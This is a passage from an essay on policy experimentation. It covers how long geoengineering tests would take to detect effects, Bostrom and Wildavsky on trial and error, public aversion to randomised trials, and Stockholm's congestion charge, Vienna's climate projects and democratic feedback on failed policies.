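If the cooling is half as large, detecting it takes four times as long. A real test would take longer, because the oceans respond slowly and warm years tend to cluster.

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) replied, based on climate model simulations, that a programme well below full scale could meaningfully test the climate's response within a decade. The figures in the table suggest that both sides can be right. A test that cooled the planet by 0.2°C could produce an answer in about a decade and would still be much smaller than a full programme. But everyone on Earth would live under it, so calling it a test rather than a small deployment makes little practical difference.

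*Why geoengineering is untested and untestable*, from the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, quotes Robock's co-author, the philosopher Martin Bunzl, comparing geoengineering with vaccines. A doctor can test a vaccine on one person without putting anyone else at risk, but nobody can close off part of the atmosphere to test geoengineering.

Harm would be harder to detect than cooling. Suppose rainfall in a farming region varies by 10 per cent from year to year, and the programme reduces it by 5 per cent. By the same calculation, detecting the loss would take about 63 years with injection and 63 without. Farmers could suffer for decades before anyone could show that the programme was responsible, and a government could blame the programme for a drought that would have happened anyway.

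Recent research confirms that results would come slowly. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) analysed existing simulations of five ways of injecting particles, such as only at the equator or at 60 degrees north and south. All five cooled the world to the same temperature, so only their regional effects distinguished them. Petchetti and Visioni trained a statistical model on annual temperature, rainfall and sea ice in some of the simulations, then tested whether it could identify the injection method in the others.

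The model could do this reliably about 8 to 14 years after injection began. In its best year it identified 13 of 15 simulations correctly, compared with three expected from guessing. No single region or measurement worked as well as all of them together. Petchetti and Visioni also cite research in which a similar method could detect within about a decade whether injection was happening at all. These results are for full-scale programmes, and the real world might be harder to interpret than simulations from the climate model that supplied the training data.

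Researchers have long proposed proceeding in stages. The plan in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) begins with laboratory work, computer models and flights that release no particles, followed by small field experiments. Even small experiments have met resistance. In 2024 Harvard researchers abandoned a plan to release up to about two kilograms of material from a balloon, after years of opposition that included objections from the Sámi Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe. In 2025 a British government agency funded a project to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere inside equipment carried by a balloon, then bring the dust back down. Experiments this small can answer questions about the particles but not about how the climate would respond.

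In late 2026 nobody had run an outdoor test large enough to measure an effect on the climate, but interest was growing. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, introduces a list of 45 research activities that would help people decide whether anyone could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage and that regulation is lagging behind.

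### Errors that leave no one to learn

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People developed their habits and institutions for handling danger through accidents, epidemics and wars, which left survivors to draw lessons. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee an existential risk and act before it happens, even if this is expensive.

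If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each time someone uses it, civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 uses. If it survives, its records will show 100 uses and no disasters, as they would if the technology were perfectly safe. People cannot distinguish the two cases by ordinary experience, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky took almost the opposite view in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He criticised what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until its supporters have shown that it will do no harm. Usually they can only show this by trying it, so the rule prevents people from learning what is safe. It also ignores the harm that the new thing would have prevented. Smallpox vaccination, for instance, killed a small number of people but saved far more.

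Wildavsky preferred resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected harm, to anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance. He accepted anticipation when people have good reason to expect a particular danger and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he thought, they would spend heavily on preventing the wrong disasters and have less left to deal with the one that happened.

Tulsa, Oklahoma, suits his argument because its floods were bad enough to make the city change its policies, but the city survived each one. The National Research Council describes how Tulsa relied on dams and levees and let people build on its floodplain. After serious floods in 1970, 1974, 1976 and 1984, the city bought land there, restricted building, set up a warning system and moved hundreds of buildings. Its residents now pay much less for flood insurance than people in many other flood-prone towns.

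| | Wildavsky | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | People can survive it and repair the damage | It could end humanity or cripple it for good |
| Speed of the harm | It appears early, while it is still small | It strikes too suddenly to correct, or nobody notices it until too late |
| Cost of caution | High, because new things also prevent harm | Small compared with what people could lose |

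Most of the harm that scientists expect from warming does not fit either set of assumptions. Bostrom listed runaway global warming as a possible existential risk, though he hoped that technology could counter it in time. Warming of 2.7°C would kill many people but would probably not end humanity. Yet it builds up for decades before people feel its full effects, so Wildavsky's assumption about speed does not hold. His argument therefore supports trial and error for flood defences, heat-pump schemes and other measures that a government can change within a few years. It does not support using trial and error to find out how much carbon dioxide the climate can take, because people could not quickly reverse the warming.

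For geoengineering, the scale of the test matters most. Wildavsky's argument gives good reason to allow a balloon to release a kilogram of particles. Any harm would be tiny and brief, and without such research a government facing a climate emergency might use the technology without understanding its effects. Opponents reply that small tests make a large programme more likely, but the tests cannot show whether this political claim is true.

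The case for a planetary test is much weaker, partly because stopping it could be dangerous. Suppose a programme hides 1°C of warming for several decades while emissions continue, and then a war or a change of government ends it. Most of the hidden warming would return within about a decade, several times faster than the planet is warming now. The longer the trial lasted, the harder it would be to end safely, so those running it would need a plan to wind it down over decades and successors willing to follow it.

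## Who decides what counts as success and who bears the risk

Governments would have to agree on the climate they wanted before anyone could judge a planetary test of geoengineering, and a result that suited Canada might deprive Indian farmers of part of the monsoon. Smaller trials can have the same problem. When a government tries out a policy, people who oppose the policy may want a different result or object to the trial itself. The verdict of a blood pressure drug trial is clear partly because doctors and patients already agree that lower blood pressure is better.

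### When people disagree about ends

Suppose a ministry has money for one of two insulation schemes and runs a perfect trial of both.

| | Carbon dioxide saved each year | Households that can now afford to heat their homes |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme A: grants for large old houses | 10,000 tonnes | 500 |
| Scheme B: insulation for social housing | 6,000 tonnes | 3,000 |

Scheme B saves 4,000 fewer tonnes but helps 2,500 more households. The ministry should choose B if it would give up more than 1.6 tonnes a year to help one more household, and A if it would not. The trial cannot determine how many tonnes the ministry should be willing to give up, but it has narrowed the dispute from whether either scheme works to how to make that trade-off.

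The political scientist Frank Fischer is less hopeful. Huitema and colleagues report his objection that experiments examine only the means of a policy and never its goals, and so may hold back thinking about policy. A city that tests ten ways to make cars cleaner, for example, will not learn from the results whether its residents would rather drive less.

Dewey's followers reply that nobody can separate means from ends so neatly. People learn what they want partly by living with attempts to get it, so they revise their goals as well as their methods.

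Stockholm's experience gives this reply some support. From January to July 2006 the city charged drivers for crossing into or out of its centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, but in a referendum that September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. Some had probably learned that the charge worked better than they expected, while others may have changed their goals after finding that they cared more about quiet streets than about driving for free.

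People also get used to bad policies, so a change of mind after a trial doesn't always mean they have learned anything. Stockholm's voters were in a good position to judge the charge because they had recently experienced the city both with and without it. The charge had stopped on 31 July, and much of the traffic had come back.

The verdict still depended on whose votes counted. Most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums rejected the charge, and many of their residents drove into the city to work. When the national government made the charge permanent in 2007, it set aside the revenue for new roads, an aim many environmentalists who had supported the charge did not share.

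### Pilots that advertise a decision

Even when people agree on what to measure, a government may not want to know the answer. Ian Sanderson's research, as summarised by Huitema and colleagues, found that Britain's New Labour governments mostly used pilots to showcase approaches they already preferred. The New Deal for Young People, which offered unemployed people aged 18 to 24 job-search help and subsidised work, started in 12 "pathfinder" areas in January 1998. It went nationwide in April, too soon for the pathfinder results to affect the decision.

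A pilot like this can still produce evidence if it leaves a comparison group. Richard Blundell and his colleagues later compared the pathfinder areas with other areas, and people young enough to qualify with people slightly too old. They estimated that the programme raised young men's chance of finding work within four months by about 5 percentage points. The estimate came too late to inform the decision to launch the programme, but it could still inform decisions about whether to continue it.

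An evaluator can do nothing about options that a government leaves out of its pilots, such as the alternatives to the investor-friendly version of the Clean Development Mechanism. *Experimentation* describes a 1998 report on the American projects, which concluded that investment would stay too low unless investors received credits. The report treated the question of whether rich countries should get credit for cuts they paid for abroad as a matter of attracting money, although it was partly a matter of fairness. The same chapter describes Dutch programmes for making energy and transport sustainable, in which officials and large companies took control of both the agenda and the evaluation.

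The chapter recommends public scrutiny and agreed rules for running experiments. One such rule, which would be easy to check, is that the government would have to say before a pilot starts which result would lead it to drop the policy. New Labour could hardly have done this for the New Deal's pathfinders, because the national launch was three months away.

The rule would not stop people from using results selectively. Huitema and colleagues cite Evelyn Brodkin and Alexander Kaufman, who found that American social policy experiments often confirmed existing ideas and that opponents used the results for advocacy. But a government has less room to reinterpret a failure if it has said in advance what would count as one.

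### Consent and the dislike of experiments

Patients usually join a drug trial voluntarily, after doctors have explained the risks, and they can leave. Residents of a district that pilots a road charge usually have not given individual consent. Defenders of policy trials answer that governments routinely impose policies without such consent, and that a trial exposes fewer people to an untested policy than a national launch would.

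Many people do not seem to accept this reasoning. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. The director printed the precautions on doctors' badges in one version and put up posters in another. In the third, the director randomly assigned patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badge scored 3.9 on average, the poster 4.4 and the experiment 2.7.

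The gap was smaller but still clear for most of the other subjects, from retirement plans to self-driving cars, though not for a basic income. Meyer and colleagues also analysed the comments that participants wrote in four of the experiments. Of those who read about a trial, 18 per cent complained that the people affected had not consented or been notified. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy for everyone made this complaint, though nobody had asked for consent there either.

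Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued in *Experimentation Aversion* that averages had misled Meyer and her colleagues. Suppose 30 per cent of diners cannot eat dairy and another 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 per cent, but a trial that assigns them at random is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if none of them dislikes experiments. The fair comparison is therefore between the experiment and the policy that each person likes less. In seven of the scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the policy each person liked less scored 3.44, though Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the second figure because each participant had rated only one option.

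In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 1,955 people to rate all the options. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than people's least favourite policy. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37 per cent ranked the experiment as the best option.

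*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) described seven replications with 5,200 people that found no common pattern of aversion to experiments. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the one direct replication had reproduced the effect and that the other six had changed the scenarios in several ways. If the effect depends so much on the wording, a survey is a poor guide to how people will react to a particular trial.

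People's actual choices may differ from their moral judgements. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, studied a German programme that gives low-income households vouchers to replace old refrigerators. Only 39 per cent of the people they questioned thought the morally best option was a randomised trial of two ways to encourage households to take part. But when another group made choices that could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 per cent chose the trial. So did 67 per cent of 75 policymakers and practitioners.

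All of these participants might later earn money by predicting what the households would do, which gave them a reason to want data. They were also choosing for other people, so the result is good evidence that the public will support a trial on someone else, but not that the households would have agreed to it.

Officials who expect objections may avoid trials. According to *Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, Norwegian agencies found it easier to launch an uncertain programme on a large scale than to introduce it gradually, because politicians wanted to show that they could act and worried that the public would not accept randomisation. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes a warning by Meyer and colleagues that officials may also run trials in secret. That would be worse than a public trial or no trial, because nobody could object or ask for the results.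 In Nautilus' *Our aversion to A/B testing on humans is dangerous*, Michelle Meyer argues that rejecting randomised experiments can leave more power with the few people who then decide by intuition.

A government can meet part of the objection by paying the people who bear the risk. Suppose a road-charge pilot costs 5,000 households an average of £300 each, and the lesson is worth £20 million to the country. The government could give every household £300, for a total of £1.5 million. Households that drive less would keep the difference, so they would still have a reason to cut their driving and the trial would still test the charge. But households that have to drive a lot would lose money, and some households would object even if they lost nothing. A local vote would give them a say without requiring each household's consent.

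### Small steps and distant institutions

Popper's critics on the left complained instead that small trials protect the existing order. In a 1968 book replying to Popper, the British Marxist Maurice Cornforth argued that reforms that leave the ownership of industry unchanged cannot remove the evils it causes. Popper's answer was that democratic reforms had already replaced the unrestrained capitalism Marx described.

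The critics are right that testing one change at a time can miss a better arrangement. Suppose a town could cut parking, run more buses, or do both, and its residents' quality of life would score as follows:

| | Same parking | Much less parking |
|---|---|---|
| Same buses | 10 | 7 |
| Many more buses | 8 | 15 |

If the town only cuts parking, people have no way to get to work. If it only adds buses, the buses run nearly empty at great expense. A government that tries each change separately will drop both and stay at 10.

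Alexander calls such a position a local optimum, like a small hill where every step leads down even though there is a higher hill nearby. Alexander proposes tackling connected problems together and accepting that life may get worse for a while. The examples are the social reforms of Britain's Attlee government after the Second World War and Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, which Battistoni describes as deeply experimental in *We need political not technological innovation*. But two successes do not show how often this approach works, and both governments acted when a crisis had made people unusually willing to accept change.

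The American philosopher Gerald Gaus explained in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) why it is hard to identify a better set of institutions. Judging institutions requires predicting how people would live under them, and our predictions are fairly reliable only for societies much like our own. Suppose experts predict a gain of 5 points whether a government changes one institution or ten, and each change typically adds an independent error of 3 points to the forecast. The chance that life will get worse is about 5 per cent if the government changes one institution and about 30 per cent if it changes ten at once. The true risk may be higher, because changed institutions also affect one another.

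Gaus saw a dilemma. The best society we can imagine may lie in a different direction from the nearest improvement, so pursuing it would mean giving up a fairly certain gain for a speculative one. This is a good reason not to rebuild a whole society, but a much weaker reason to reject the town's plan, which changes only two things. A town that has never had both good buses and little parking can also improve its forecast by visiting one that does.

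Small packages of this kind still leave most combinations untried, because, as with Ostrom's fishery rules, there are far too many to test.

In climate politics, the charge of conservatism is the complaint about power that Battistoni made against experimentalist governance. Sabel and Victor quote a similar objection from the political scientist Jessica Green, who thinks the approach will achieve little until governments address the conflicts between winners and losers. They reply to both critics that the approach puts pressure on those who could block a policy.

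### Vienna's climate experiments

By the early 2020s, some researchers who had watched cities run climate experiments for more than a decade were losing patience. *Revisiting the promise of eco-political experimentation* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue on the subject, contrasts early hopes for such projects with the widening gap between countries' climate goals and their emissions. One contributor to the issue, the political theorist Margaret Haderer, argued that experiments can help a government escape responsibility. She called the result "organized irresponsibility", a phrase associated with the sociologist Ulrich Beck.

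Haderer's example was Vienna, which aims to be carbon neutral by 2040. The city listed more than 150 climate projects on its website and presented about three-quarters of them as experiments, including parcel deliveries by cargo bicycle and the renovation of a nineteenth-century housing block. Yet Vienna owns about a quarter of its housing and has the legal powers of a province, so it could do much more by itself. Of the four city officials Haderer interviewed, one wanted to leave "traditional understandings of the state" behind and help others to act, and another could not see how the city would reach its 2040 goals.

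The arithmetic supports the second official. Suppose a city of a million homes runs 150 projects that each halve the emissions of 200 homes. Together they reach 3 per cent of homes and cut household emissions by 1.5 per cent. To reach the other homes, the city needs rules or spending that apply to all of them.

Haderer does not oppose experiments, but she wants governments to turn what they learn from them into binding decisions. She argues that laws citizens have agreed to can protect freedom instead of restricting it. Her case illustrates a risk but does not show how common it is, and Vienna might have avoided unpopular rules even without experiments. In *Governing the climate in the Paris era*, Steig and Oels (2025) extend the criticism beyond cities, applying the same phrase to climate governance since the Paris Agreement.

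Another contributor, the political theorist John Meyer, defended experimentalism as Dewey understood it. He argued that the alternative is the absolutism Dewey opposed, which he saw both in economists and policymakers who treated global carbon pricing as the answer and in revolutionaries who want an enlightened minority to lead everyone else. He thought neither group could deliver the certainty it offers. He also denied that experiments have to be small or local, and counted campaigns against oil pipelines and campaigns to make universities sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies as democratic experiments.

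This answers the complaint about smallness, but it is hard to say what result would count against a protest campaign. Huitema and colleagues, adapting a remark of Wildavsky's, warn that if everything is an experiment, then maybe nothing is. A carbon price is also not absolutist in itself, since the European Union has revised its price repeatedly and researchers have measured the effects of many others.

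Haderer's and John Meyer's views are closer than they seem. A city could pass a binding rule requiring every landlord to replace gas boilers, apply it to half the districts two years before the rest, and publish the results. That would be the kind of collective decision Haderer wants, and the city would still be ready to revise it.

### How a democracy finds out that a policy has failed

Voters in Stockholm could judge a trial that officials had designed. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) that such public judgement is one of democracy's main strengths. Following Dewey, she treated policies as experiments, and votes, protests, petitions and a free press as ways for a society to learn what went wrong. People harmed by a policy can use them to report problems that officials did not think to measure.

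Anderson contrasted this with a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If 101 voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. On this account, people on the losing side should conclude that they were probably wrong and stop arguing. Anderson thought a society needs them to keep arguing, because they are the most likely to notice when the policy fails.

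One of her examples was the community forestry groups that the economist Bina Agarwal had studied in India and Nepal. Men ran most of the groups and often banned villagers from collecting firewood. Women did most of the collecting and knew the forest well, but had little say in the rules. Many had no other fuel for cooking, so they broke the ban or walked much further for wood. A group that judged its rules only by how well the trees grew back could have missed the burden on these women.

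Elections are an imprecise way to detect failed policies. In Australia, for example, voters had to judge a carbon price together with everything else the government had done. Elections also reveal the drawbacks of a climate policy better than the harm from having none, because voters feel a higher fuel bill within weeks, while many of the people whom warming will harm most live abroad or are not yet born, and have no vote.

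Authoritarian governments can also measure results, and China has run hundreds of policy pilots. But if people cannot safely criticise a policy, the government depends on figures from officials who want to please it. Alexander recounts that Soviet planners judged factories by how much raw material they used, and that in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers dangerously heavy. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain from villages based on these reports, and tens of millions of people starved while no newspaper was free to report it.

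Such governments do receive some complaints, which can lead them to correct a policy. In late 2017, officials in northern China removed coal stoves from many villages to reduce air pollution, in some places before gas heating was ready. A state newspaper reported that pupils in Hebei province were having lessons in the playground because it was warmer than their classrooms. The story spread online, and the environment ministry soon let places without a working alternative burn coal again.

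Officials' counts of converted homes would not have revealed the problem. The correction came through the press, as Anderson would expect, but only because the authorities let the story appear. If they decide which complaints the public hears, a lack of complaints from a trial area is weak evidence that the policy harmed nobody. A foreign government that wants to copy the policy would need to talk to the residents in a place where they could answer freely.
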